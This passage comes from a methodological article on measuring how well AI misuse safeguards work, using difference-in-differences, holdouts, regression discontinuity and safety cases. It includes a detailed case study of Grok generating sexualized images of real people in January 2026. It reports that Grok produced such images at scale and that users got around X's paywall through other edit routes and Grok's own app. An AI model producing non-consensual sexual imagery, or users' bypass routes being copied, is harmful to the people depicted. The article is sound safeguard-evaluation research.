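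A company that reports "no significant effect" from such data has learned very little. It should publish the interval of −70 to +30, which shows that the data are compatible with both a useless safeguard and a perfect one. A significant result would also be misleading. With a standard error of 26, an estimate must be at least 50 per million in either direction to be significant, so any significant reduction would be at least two and a half times the true effect.

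Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which for an effect of −20 requires a standard error of about 7. To reach that, the company would need about 2.6 million conversations per tier and period if incidents were independent, or 26 million if the variance were ten times as large. With the tier shocks assumed earlier, no number of conversations would be enough, because the standard error cannot fall below 10.

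### Catastrophic misuse

This design cannot measure a safeguard's effect on the rarest and worst misuse. Suppose that, without a safeguard, the model gives someone decisive help with a biological weapon once in every 100 million conversations. Then there is at least a 92% chance that the example's 8 million conversations include no such case. In that case, DiD would be zero whether the classifier stopped every attempt or none. Finding no cases in 2 million conversations rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 1.5 per million, which is 150 times the assumed rate.

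To have an 80% chance of detecting a safeguard that halved the rate, the company would need about 110 cases in each tier before the safeguard started. At one case per 100 million conversations, that means 11 billion conversations per tier. The company could count milder requests on the same subjects instead, but it would have to assume that the classifier works as well against a rare expert as against the amateurs who make most of those requests.

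## What does the January 2026 Grok paywall show about the design?

In January 2026, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, flooded the social network X with sexualized images of real people, so misuse was common enough to measure. X responded with a paywall that limited Grok's public image generation to subscribers. For about five days, free users looked like a restricted tier and paying users like an unrestricted one. But xAI restricted paying users too, and nobody has published the counts that a difference-in-differences estimate would need.

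### From the surge to a restriction on everyone

People could tag the @Grok account in a post and get a public reply, use a private chatbot inside X called Grok on X, or go to Grok's own app and website. The surge came mainly through the public account.

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) is the most detailed record of what the companies changed, and it relies heavily on what X and xAI told the regulator. The table also draws on *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, and *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026).

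| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 23–24, 2025 | X adds an "Edit Image" button to pictures, including other people's |
| December 28 | X and xAI start investigating sexualized images made with Grok |
| December 31 | Musk posts a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surge |
| January 3, 2026 | Musk warns that people who make illegal content with Grok will face consequences |
| January 8 | xAI limits @Grok's images to subscribers and blocks requests to that account for sexualized deepfakes |
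| January 12 | The UK regulator Ofcom opens an investigation; Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok |
| January 14 | X announces a restriction on all its users, and xAI extends the block to the other two routes |

Several sources date the paywall to January 9. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) describes it as in force that Friday, and Fortune had published a story about it by 7:05 a.m. New York time. X probably introduced it overnight, so the date depends on the time zone. Time zones may also explain why AI Forensics lists the later announcement under January 15, while Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) places it on Wednesday, January 14. The apparent comparison period therefore runs from January 9 to January 13.

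### Counting the images

Conger and colleagues used data from Tweet Binder, which collects posts on X. The @Grok account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's bikini picture and more than 4.4 million, about fourteen times as many, in the nine days from December 31 to January 8.

Four research efforts, including these three, estimated how many of the images were sexual. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2026), in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children*, took a random sample from the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, collected images for AI Forensics without filtering for content, but did not claim the collection was exhaustive. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*, reported that the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh examined a single 24-hour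 period.

| Estimate | Images examined | Dates | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | January 1–7 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | December 29 – January 8 | Photorealistic sexualized images of anyone | 65% |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | December 25 – January 1 | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |
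| Oh, in Nolan | One day's output | Early January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | 85% |

The first two estimates come to about 1.8 million and 3 million images. Differences in definition account for some of the gap. The Center for Countering Digital Hate included men as well as women, and it counted any photorealistic picture of a person in swimwear. About 81% of Bouchaud's images of people in minimal attire showed women. Those images made up 43% of all the images Bouchaud examined, which is close to the Times's figure.

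AI models did most of the labelling. The reporters checked a selection of the models' results by hand, and Bouchaud checked 100 images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate reported that its tool had an F1 score of 95%, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The Center did not have the prompts or the original pictures, so it could not tell which images lacked the subject's consent.

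The totals are also uncertain. Oh counted about 6,700 sexualized images an hour. If those were 85% of the output, Grok was making about 190,000 images a day, well under half the Times's average. Either Oh chose a quiet day, or one of the collections left out many images or included many that it shouldn't have. None of the four estimates gives separate daily figures for free and paying users.

### What the 22% implies

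The only published figure on tiers comes from AI Forensics, which found that verified users made 22% of the account's images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. If verified users are paying users, free users made the other 78% before the paywall. The total would therefore fall by 78% if paid use stayed constant.

Verified users and paying users may not be the same people, for instance if X gives a popular account its badge for free. Few of the subscribers making images after the paywall can have lacked a badge, because only subscribers should have been able to make images and virtually all the images came from verified accounts. Any verified users who did not pay would make the subscribers' share smaller than 22% and the fall larger than 78%.

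The "virtually all" share is not evidence that misuse fell, because an enforced paywall raises subscribers' share of public images to 100% no matter how many they make.

Even a 78% drop would look like a success or a failure depending on the baseline. If subscribers also made 22% of the images during the surge, they were making about 108,000 a day. This is 78% below the surge average but three times what the account had produced for all users before Musk's post.

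### Paying users faced a restriction too

The design requires paying users to have remained without a safeguard until January 14. But according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, on January 8, the same day as the paywall, xAI stopped the @Grok account from answering requests for sexualized deepfakes of identifiable people. That block also applied to subscribers.

| Route to Grok | Who sees the images | Paywall | Block on sexualized deepfakes |
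|---|---|---|---|
| @Grok account | Anyone who can see the thread | January 8 | January 8 |
| Grok on X | Only the user, unless they share a link | None before January 14 | January 14 |
| Grok's app and website | Only the user, unless they share a link | None before January 14 | January 14 |

On these dates, the @Grok account never had a paywall without a block. The five-day comparison was between free users subject to both measures and paying users subject only to the block.

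AI Forensics' images support the same conclusion. About half of the images from December 25 to January 1 showed people in minimal attire, compared with less than 10% of those from January 13–14. Some of the later images may date from after the January 14 announcement, but probably not all of them.

The fall alone does not prove that xAI had restricted subscribers, because the paywall also changed who was making the images. If only 10% of subscribers' images had ever shown people in minimal attire, the share for free users would have had to be about 65% to reach 53% overall. Removing the free users would then have produced the whole drop without any block. Such a large difference between the two groups is hard to believe. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, told Fortune that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified. Together with the regulator's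 dates, this makes the block the better explanation.

The block of January 8 was probably incomplete. On January 14, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, including for premium subscribers. X would have had little reason to announce this if the first block had already worked. So between those dates subscribers were under a restriction of unknown strength, and DiD would subtract its effect from the estimate for free users.

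### Why free users' public images had to fall

A paywall on public replies blocks free users' harmful and harmless images alike, whereas a classifier may or may not recognise a harmful request. If X enforces the paywall, the number of public images from free users therefore drops to zero almost automatically. We learn little about misuse by comparing that drop with the change in paid use, as three invented cases show. Each case starts with 100 public images, divided in the proportions AI Forensics found.

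| After the paywall | Free users | Paying users | DiD | Public images the paywall prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 78 → 0 | 22 → 22 | −78 | 78 |
| Some free users subscribe and make 8 images | 78 → 0 | 22 → 30 | −86 | 70 |
| Demand halves in both tiers for other reasons | 78 → 0 | 22 → 11 | −67 | 39 |

In the second case, DiD counts the 8 images that moved as an extra success for the paywall. In the third, free users would have made only 39 images even without the paywall, but DiD subtracts only the 11 that paying users stopped making. Using percentages doesn't fix this, because free users end at zero in every case, so the estimate is always a 100% reduction whatever the paying users do.

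The sexualized share of images is no better as an outcome, because free users have no public images after the paywall, which leaves their share undefined. The useful outcome is the number of sexualized images people made anywhere on Grok, with users grouped by whether they subscribed before the paywall.

### Where free users could go

Free users could keep making images without subscribing. Tech Brew (2026) reported that people found simple workarounds within hours. According to TechSpot, the limit applied only to public replies to the chatbot, and free users could still edit pictures on X's desktop site or by pressing and holding an image in the app. Grok's separate app also remained free. On the afternoon of January 15, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still change a picture through the edit button.

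Counts of public posts, such as Tweet Binder's, don't include pictures that people made by these routes. TechSpot suggested that X aimed to keep controversial edits out of the public feed.

Moving an image out of public view can still reduce the harm it does. In Bouchaud's data, 95% of the posts that mentioned @Grok were replies, nearly all of them to somebody else's post. If a stranger altered a woman's photo, the result could appear directly beneath the original, where she and her followers would see it. This doesn't happen with a private image unless the user shares it, so an evaluation should count public and private images separately as well as together.

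Grok's website was a source of explicit material after the paywall. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations on January 19, five days after xAI said it had extended the block there, and the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. Desmarais reports in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that Grok declined when a Euronews reporter asked it for a sexual image on January 20. The block seems to have worked unevenly.

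The 2,000 conversations don't show how much misuse the paywall displaced. Outsiders can see only the website conversations that users share, so the sample is unlikely to be typical. Grok had offered a "Spicy Mode" for adult content since August 2025, and AI Forensics and Wired were already reporting on explicit images from the website on January 7. Without a count from before the paywall, we can't tell whether such images became more common after it.

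Other free users could pay for a subscription, which St. Clair said cost $8 a month. To class these people as free users, an analyst would need to know each account's status on January 7. An outsider who checks verification badges weeks later may not be able to tell. St. Clair, for example, said X had removed hers after she spoke out.

Some users may have left for another provider. Oh found that the five other leading sites for sexualized deepfakes averaged 79 new undressing images an hour. If 5% of Grok's 6,700 images an hour had moved to those sites, they would have gained about 335 an hour, enough for outside researchers to notice.

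### Would the surge have faded anyway?

X restricted free users at the end of the most active nine days in the data, so regression to the mean is a serious possibility. People might have tired within two weeks of a joke that spread because a famous person took part, or the new edit button might have created a lasting habit. We can't tell which from the published totals, because X introduced the paywall before anyone could see how the surge would end.

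Parallel trends would require that, without the paywall, free and paying users would have lost interest at the same pace, and there are reasons to doubt this. Free users already had daily limits on image-making, according to Bloomberg Law, while subscribers may have been heavier users with more settled habits. Newcomers drawn in by the bikini craze were perhaps more likely to have free accounts. If so, free use would have fallen faster after the craze even without the paywall, and the DiD estimate would wrongly include that difference in the paywall's effect.

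Other pressures on users may have affected the tiers differently. X was suspending accounts that repeatedly broke its rules, and Musk had threatened consequences on January 3. Subscribers had payment details on file, so they had more reason to worry about being identified. The blocks in Malaysia and Indonesia would have reduced free use more than paid use if subscriptions were less common there. Anticipation is probably a smaller concern, since there is no sign that X told users about the paywall in advance. The public outcry may still have led some to expect a restriction.

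### Evidence that could settle it

No one appears to have published a causal study of the paywall or daily counts of Grok's images by tier. The closest work is Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's study of deepfake forums, which concerns a different intervention. In that study, requests on 4chan did not return to their earlier trend until about May 19, three weeks after the vote in Congress, so five days of data on Grok would have captured only users' first reactions.

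X gave the Canadian regulator one figure, saying in March 2026 that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by approximately half. The regulator objected that X had not said what total it had halved. The figure is also difficult to reconcile with AI Forensics' data. Before the paywall, 53 of every 100 public images showed people in minimal attire. For that number to halve while the share fell below 10%, the account would have had to post more than 260 images for every 100 it posted before. But Conger and colleagues reported that the paywall had significantly reduced the number of images. X was presumably counting something else, such as a narrower set of violations or a different period.

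User reports would be a poor substitute. By March 6, X had removed 126 posts containing child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images based on reports from Canada, where it had about 8.8 million daily users. xAI told the regulator that it could not reliably produce a similar breakdown for Grok's own app and website.

In late January, the Michigan Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states acknowledged that the measures "appear to have reduced the volume of this content", but asked for assurances that they were effective and durable. The public evidence supports the claim that sexualized images in @Grok's public replies fell, but it is not enough to estimate how much of the fall was due to the paywall.

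A credible estimate would need records that only X and xAI could supply:

- Daily requests and images for each account on all three routes, starting well before the edit button appeared in December.
- Each account's subscription status immediately before the paywall, and the dates of any later changes or suspensions.
- The hour at which each restriction took effect on each route.
- Labels from one fixed classifier, with human checks, for every route and date.

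The exact hours matter because the paywall and the block might not have started together. If the paywall came several hours earlier, hourly data would include a short period in which subscribers were unrestricted. The classifier would need a definition of minimal attire wide enough to catch substitutes, because after January 14 Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The company could also use the prompts and original pictures to judge which images showed real people who had not consented.

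Even with those records, a DiD estimate would measure only the effect of adding the paywall to the block, and it would still depend on how the surge would have faded in each group without the paywall.

Some of this information may still become public. X and xAI have promised the Canadian regulator quarterly reports with statistics on how well their safeguards work. Two state attorneys general are suing several of Musk's companies over the images, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). Those lawsuits could bring internal records into court. The European Commission has ordered X to preserve its internal documents and data about Grok, but only until the end of 2026.

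## Which designs work when the unrestricted tier is a poor comparison?

The Grok paywall left outsiders without a clearly unrestricted group of users for comparison. A company that plans ahead can create such a group by using a lottery to decide which users get the safeguard first. If a lottery is impossible or unethical, other designs can replace the unrestricted tier or correct for its faults, but each requires its own assumptions.

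### A lottery inside one tier

In the running example, the company could have switched on the classifier for a random half of the restricted tier's accounts and kept the other half as a temporary holdout. The holdout's misuse rate would estimate the counterfactual directly, without assuming equal absolute changes (which gives 56) or equal percentage changes (which gives 48). Shocks to the whole tier, such as a news story or model update, would reach both halves and so would not distort the estimate.

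When a safeguard is rolled out in random order, every account eventually gets it, and the accounts still waiting serve as the comparison group. Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, released a filter for offensive comments in five randomised waves in 2022. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, analysed 100,000 of its members. Members entered the trial when they opened a thread containing a comment the filter could hide, and were randomly assigned to have the filter on or off. Average views of offensive comments fell from 2.29 to 2.07 in the test group and rose from 2.25 to 2.35 in the control group. The DiD estimate is −0.33 views, and the after-only difference is −0.28, which is the 12% reduction they report. Both estimates are valid because assignment was random, and they differ only by chance.

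The filter had a small effect because it could hide a comment only after someone had reported it. In a second trial, Nextdoor scored posts as soon as members wrote them, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%. Neither filter significantly changed how often members visited or what they wrote. This is weak evidence about rare behaviour. The trials could reliably detect changes of 0.02 standard deviations, but in the first trial that was roughly half the average number of offensive comments per member, so a fall of a third could easily have gone unnoticed.

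Because misuse is rare, choosing the size of the holdout also means trading precision against harm. Suppose the classifier lowers misuse from 56 to 36 per million conversations, incidents are independent, and the tier has 2 million conversations. Withholding the classifier from half of them gives a standard error of about 10 per million and allows 20 harmful uses that the classifier would have prevented. A 5% holdout allows only 2, but its standard error is about 24 per million, which is larger than the effect of 20 per million.

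### Accounts, organisations or regions

Assigning individual accounts gives the most precise estimate if the accounts behave independently, but they often don't. Developers in one organisation share code and API keys, and a blocked user can open a second account that is assigned to the holdout.

Suppose both halves would have had 56 harmful uses per million without the classifier. It blocks 20 per million in the restricted half, and half of that misuse reappears in the holdout. The rates are then 36 and 66, a difference of −30. Once the classifier covers everyone, those users can't move to a holdout, and the effect is −20 if they find no other way around it. Celli and colleagues cite work by Sobel showing that an analyst who ignores spillovers can conclude that an intervention helps when it harms both the people who receive it and those who don't.

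Assigning whole organisations keeps colleagues in the same group, and assigning whole regions also captures movement between local accounts. Both approaches leave fewer independent units, which leads to the problems of few-group inference described earlier.

The company can measure the spillover by randomising twice, a design that Celli and colleagues trace to Hudgens and Halloran. It first randomly assigns each region to have the classifier on either 90% or 10% of accounts, then randomly picks which accounts in each region get it. If unrestricted accounts have more misuse in the 90% regions, blocked misuse is probably moving to them. This still assumes that little misuse moves between regions.

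### When withholding a safeguard is unacceptable

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) gives two reasons why platforms seldom run such experiments on moderation: leaving some users unmoderated exposes other people to harmful content, and malicious users could exploit the lack of moderation. The people at risk from an AI holdout are also mostly outsiders, such as the recipients of phishing emails, who never agreed to take part.

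A short holdout is easiest to defend when the company does not know whether the safeguard does more good than harm, for example because it blocks many legitimate requests. It is also easier to defend if the company could not have applied the safeguard to everyone at once. It becomes harder to defend as evidence accumulates that the safeguard works.

No holdout is acceptable for severe misuse, such as help with biological weapons or child sexual abuse, because one extra successful misuse could do more damage than the knowledge is worth. Catastrophic misuse is also too rare for a trial to measure. A company can keep the blocks for severe categories on for everyone and randomise only the blocks for milder categories.

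### Comparing requests near the threshold

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied Facebook's comment moderation without withholding it. Facebook's classifier gave each comment a score from 0 to 1. Facebook hid comments above one threshold and deleted those above a higher one, with a warning to the commenter. Comments just above and just below a threshold are nearly alike, so a jump in commenters' later behaviour at that point is probably an effect of the intervention. This method is called regression discontinuity. Their version is "fuzzy" because user reports could lead to the removal of a comment below the threshold, and other systems could spare one above it.

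Deleting a comment reduced the commenter's later rule-breaking, according to estimates from 412 million comments. Commenters also posted less at first, but only the fall in rule-breaking lasted. Hiding comments, much like the filters on Nextdoor, had small effects that were not statistically significant. A safeguard that users notice may therefore change their behaviour more than one they don't notice.

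An AI company could make the same comparison between users whose requests scored just above and just below its blocking threshold. Because the score doesn't fully determine who is blocked, the company would divide the jump in later misuse at the threshold by the jump in the probability of being blocked. If later harmful requests fall by 0.12 per user at the threshold and the probability of a block rises from 10% to 90%, the effect of a block is −0.12 / 0.8 = −0.15 requests per user. But the estimate applies only to borderline requests, many of them harmless. It is weak evidence about people whose requests score far above the threshold, and it leaves out people who never send a harmful request because they know about the classifier.

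### Running the classifier silently

Before launch, a company can let a classifier score real conversations without blocking any. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes such a "shadow deployment" on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The system flagged 0.05% of queries, or 500 per million, so at the running example's misuse rates most flags would be false alarms. Anthropic treats the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, which is nearly correct when misuse is that rare.

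Silent running shows how many requests the classifier would block and, if reviewers check a sample, how many of those are harmless. It cannot show what people do after a refusal. Anthropic separately tested resistance to determined attackers with about 1,700 hours of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat a safeguard).

Suppose the silent classifier recognises two-thirds of the misuse in the restricted tier. If nobody changed their behaviour, switching it on would prevent about 37 of the 56 harmful uses per million expected without it. If a later trial measures a reduction of only 20, then about 17 per million that it was expected to prevent still happened, probably because users rephrased their requests or tried again. The company can use this difference to estimate how much users adapt to the safeguard.

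Such responses can be large. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment on a social platform in which the intervention reduced the number of toxic posts users viewed by 27% but raised the probability that they shared a toxic post they viewed by 18%. Together, these changes imply that toxic shares fell by roughly 14% (0.73 × 1.18 ≈ 0.86), about half the drop that the change in views alone would imply.

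The company could also make a trial more precise by entering users into the lottery only when the silent classifier flags them, much as Nextdoor enrolled people who opened an affected thread. But an AI company would then be answering requests that its own system had just marked as harmful, which is much harder to defend than leaving a classifier off.

### Subtracting a category the safeguard does not cover

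Some safeguards cover only one kind of misuse. A triple difference uses an uncovered kind to estimate the bias in DiD and subtracts it:

triple difference = DiD for the covered category − DiD for the uncovered category

Suppose that the classifier in the running example blocks only requests about cyberattacks, and that the company also counts requests for harassing messages.

| Misuse per million conversations | Pre-period | Post-period | Change |
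|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, restricted tier | 60 | 36 | −24 |
| Cyber, unrestricted tier | 20 | 16 | −4 |
| Harassment, restricted tier | 30 | 29 | −1 |
| Harassment, unrestricted tier | 10 | 12 | +2 |

The DiD estimate is −20 for cyber misuse and −3 for harassment, so the triple difference is −17. The classifier could not have directly caused the −3, so the analyst treats it as a measure of how much the tiers were diverging.

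Olden and Møen (2022) show in *The Triple Difference Estimator* that the estimate is correct if both DiDs have the same bias, even if neither satisfies parallel trends. This means that without the safeguard, the gap between the tiers would have changed by the same amount for cyber misuse as for harassment. A shock can affect both categories equally in one tier, or both tiers equally in one category, but it must not affect cyber misuse in one tier alone. *Improving causal inference in interrupted time series analysis* (2026) warns that the estimate can stay biased if the two gaps change for different reasons. The stronger model discussed earlier raised cyber misuse by 6 and harassment by only 3, so half the bias would remain.

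The meaning of "the same amount" again depends on the scale. In percentages, the ratio of ratios is 0.75 for cyber misuse and (29 / 30) / (12 / 10) = 0.81 for harassment. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.93, a 7% reduction, or about 3 harmful uses per million instead of 17. The extra subtraction also adds noise. If incidents are independent, it raises the standard error from 8.1 to 10.3, and the 95% interval around −17 includes zero.

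Adjusting for user characteristics takes more care in triple differences than in DiD. *Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators* (Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna, 2025) shows that subtracting one adjusted DiD from another can give a badly biased answer, because each averages over a different mix of users. The correct calculation combines three comparisons, each between cyber misuse in the restricted tier and one other row of the table. Without adjustment these are −20, −23 and −26, and −20 − 23 + 26 gives −17 again. When the paper's method was applied to China's emissions trading scheme, the estimated effect on low-carbon patents was smaller than the standard regression implied and no longer statistically significant.

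Their framework also assumes that whatever makes a unit eligible for the intervention is fixed, but misusers can change category. If blocked cybercriminals turn to harassment and add 5 per million to it in the restricted tier, DiD for harassment becomes +2 and the triple difference becomes −22, so the displaced harm makes the safeguard look more effective. If the company instead bans cybercriminals who also harassed people, harassment falls too and the estimate understates the benefit. The uncovered category should therefore attract different people from the covered one but respond to the same news and model releases, and few categories meet both conditions.

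### Building a comparison from several groups

Synthetic control replaces the single unrestricted tier with a weighted average of several unaffected groups. The analyst chooses weights, normally positive and adding up to one, so that the average follows the restricted tier as closely as possible before the safeguard. After the safeguard starts, the average with the same weights estimates what would have happened in the restricted tier without it.

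Suppose the company has not launched the classifier in two countries, where misuse rates are 80 and 40 per million. Weighting them equally gives 60, which matches the restricted tier's starting rate. If the two countries' rates then fall to 68 and 36, the same weights give a counterfactual of 52. The restricted tier's later rate is also 36, so the estimated effect is 36 − 52 = −16 per million. But with only one pre-period, many combinations of countries could produce 60. The weights are more credible if they also reproduce the restricted tier's earlier rates of 57, 67 and 64.

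A weighted average of comparison groups can't exceed the highest rate among them. If the company restricted the tier with the most misuse, there may be no average that matches it, and the unrestricted tier's rate of 20 is too low to help. Some versions of this design allow a constant gap between the restricted tier and the average, so the weights only need to match changes over time. Every version still requires groups that the safeguard does not affect.

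### Forecasting from each tier's own past

Forecast-based methods don't need an unaffected group. The analyst predicts each tier's misuse from its own history and subtracts the prediction from the observed misuse. Because the history predates the safeguard, spillovers cannot affect it. The table applies three simple forecasts to the running example, where the rates before the safeguard were 57, 67, 64 and 60 in the restricted tier and 19, 21, 21 and 20 in the unrestricted tier.

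| Forecast | Restricted tier: forecast, effect | Unrestricted tier: forecast, effect |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the last period | 60, −24 | 20, −4 |
| Average of four periods | 62, −26 | 20.25, −4.25 |
| Straight line | 63.5, −27.5 | 21, −5 |

DiD would subtract the unrestricted tier's −4 from the −24. Using a forecast instead means counting the −4 as a spillover benefit of the safeguard. Counting it is correct if the safeguard deterred people in the unrestricted tier, but not if the company retrained the model in the meantime.

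Celli and colleagues set out three assumptions for these methods: (1) there is no anticipation, as in DiD, (2) the process that generates the outcome stays stable apart from the intervention, and (3) past data contain enough information to predict the outcome accurately. Under these assumptions, forecasts give the total effect on the restricted tier and on the whole population, even if the analyst doesn't know which users the spillovers reached. They don't separate the classifier's direct effect on the restricted tier from the effect of spillovers within it.

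Celli and colleagues compared DiD with forecasting in simulations of 3,109 US counties, 200 of which received an invented policy that also affected their neighbours. When the analyst knew which counties were exposed, DiD was almost unbiased and far more precise than forecasting. When the analyst used a 30-kilometre rule that missed 89% of the exposed untreated counties, DiD underestimated the average effect on all counties by 0.41, against a true value of 0.77. A machine-learning forecast was off by only 0.03 on average, but its estimates had a standard deviation of 0.55, so in a typical run the biased DiD estimate was closer to the truth. The simulation included shocks common to every county, which DiD subtracts and a forecast cannot predict.

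Forecasting is difficult for AI products because new models, jailbreaks and news stories all disturb the process that must stay stable for the forecast to work. Celli and colleagues recommend the approach mainly for short-term effects, and their analysis of police guards in Buenos Aires covered just two months. A company could get a usable forecast for the first weeks after launch if it has a long history of consistent counts and makes no other changes during those weeks.

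### After a holdout ends

A holdout that lasts a month cannot show whether the safeguard still works after a year. Proximal DiD addresses this problem. Park, Lipkovich and colleagues designed it for medical trials in which the control group later receives the drug while an outside group of patients stays untreated (*Proximal Difference-in-Differences for Causal Learning under Confounding and Outcome Drift*, 2026). They say it also applies to online experiments. In a safeguard study, the holdout would be the control group and the unrestricted tier would be the outside group.

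Ordinary DiD would assume that the former holdout would have followed the unrestricted tier's trend. Park and colleagues assume parallel trends only among users who are alike in both their recorded and their hidden traits, such as criminal intent. The influence of a hidden trait may change over time. Since nobody observes it, the method needs two kinds of stand-in:

- A trend proxy, recorded in both groups, which is related to the hidden trait but not otherwise to group membership. Park and colleagues suggest past use of unrelated features.
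- A source proxy, which helps to predict group membership but has no direct effect on the trend. They suggest network delay or the timing of a promotional banner.

Within the unrestricted tier, the analyst uses the source proxy to learn how the trend proxy predicts changes in misuse. The analyst then applies that relationship to the holdout and adds the predicted change to the holdout's last unrestricted rate to get the counterfactual misuse rate.

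In a simulation modelled on an Alzheimer's trial, the method's bias was −0.005, against −0.607 for a combination of synthetic control and DiD. But Park and colleagues generated those data with a valid trend proxy, and finding one for criminal intent would be much harder. The method also requires every type of user to appear in both groups, which vetting can prevent. It assumes no spillovers, so it can help with selection into tiers but not if blocked users move to the unrestricted one.

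### Evidence from before launch

For the most severe misuse, a company needs evidence before anyone can attempt it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer might argue that risk will stay below a set threshold. Red-teamers try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each success takes. The developer then adds the time an attacker would lose to account bans, which it measures separately.

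A risk model then converts time into harm:

risk = number of attempts × average probability of success × damage per success

Safeguards lower the probability of success by making each attempt take longer. Suppose a novice needs 60 days of work with an unprotected model to have a given chance of success, and evading the safeguards takes another 40. If 30% of would-be attackers would persist for 60 days but only 10% for 100, the safeguards cut the number of successes by two-thirds. The risk the AI system adds is the total risk minus the risk that would exist without it.

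This approach forecasts whether the remaining risk is tolerable, whereas DiD estimates how much a safeguard has already changed common misuse. The forecast depends on assumptions about people the developer has not observed. Clymer and colleagues assume that the number of attempts is fixed, that attempts are independent, and that the AI system affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. They also assume that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, and that the red team is at least as capable as the attackers. The forecast therefore leaves out people whom a safeguard deters from trying, and those who give up and use another company's model.

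Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose cautious versions of them. They also want red-teaming to continue after launch, with a month to correct any rise in risk. Data from a trial on milder misuse could improve the model's inputs, for instance by showing how long blocked users keep trying, but the most determined attackers may persist for longer.

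### Choosing a design and committing to it

| Design | Data needed | What it estimates | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random holdout or rollout | Misuse by assigned group | Effect within the tier | Blocked users reach the holdout |
| Threshold comparison | Scores, blocks and later behaviour | Effect of a block on borderline users | Says little about clear-cut misuse |
| Silent classifier | Scores and checked labels | What the classifier would block | Users adapt after launch |
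| Triple difference | Two misuse categories in both tiers | Effect on the covered category | Users change category, or the biases differ |
| Synthetic control | Several unaffected groups, long history | Effect on the restricted tier | No combination matches the tier |
| Forecast | Long, stable history | Total effect, including spillovers | Another change at the same time |
| Proximal DiD | An ended holdout, an outside group, two proxies | Long-term effect on the trial's users | Invalid proxies or spillovers |
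| Safety case | Red-team times, expert estimates | Expected risk after launch | Real attackers behave differently |

For common, less severe misuse, a rollout in random order is usually the best choice, because the company controls the main assumption instead of having to argue for it. Whichever design it picks, it should put these decisions in writing before launch:

- Who gets the safeguard and when, with a stored copy of the lottery's results.
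- Which kinds of misuse rule out a holdout, and how much harm would end one early.
- The main outcome, its denominator and scale, and the frozen classifier that will count it.
- The comparison groups or uncovered category, and why the safeguard should not affect them.
- Any forecasts, saved with the code that produced them.
- Which model releases and price changes the company will postpone during the study.
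- The date of the analysis, and a promise to publish the result whatever it is.
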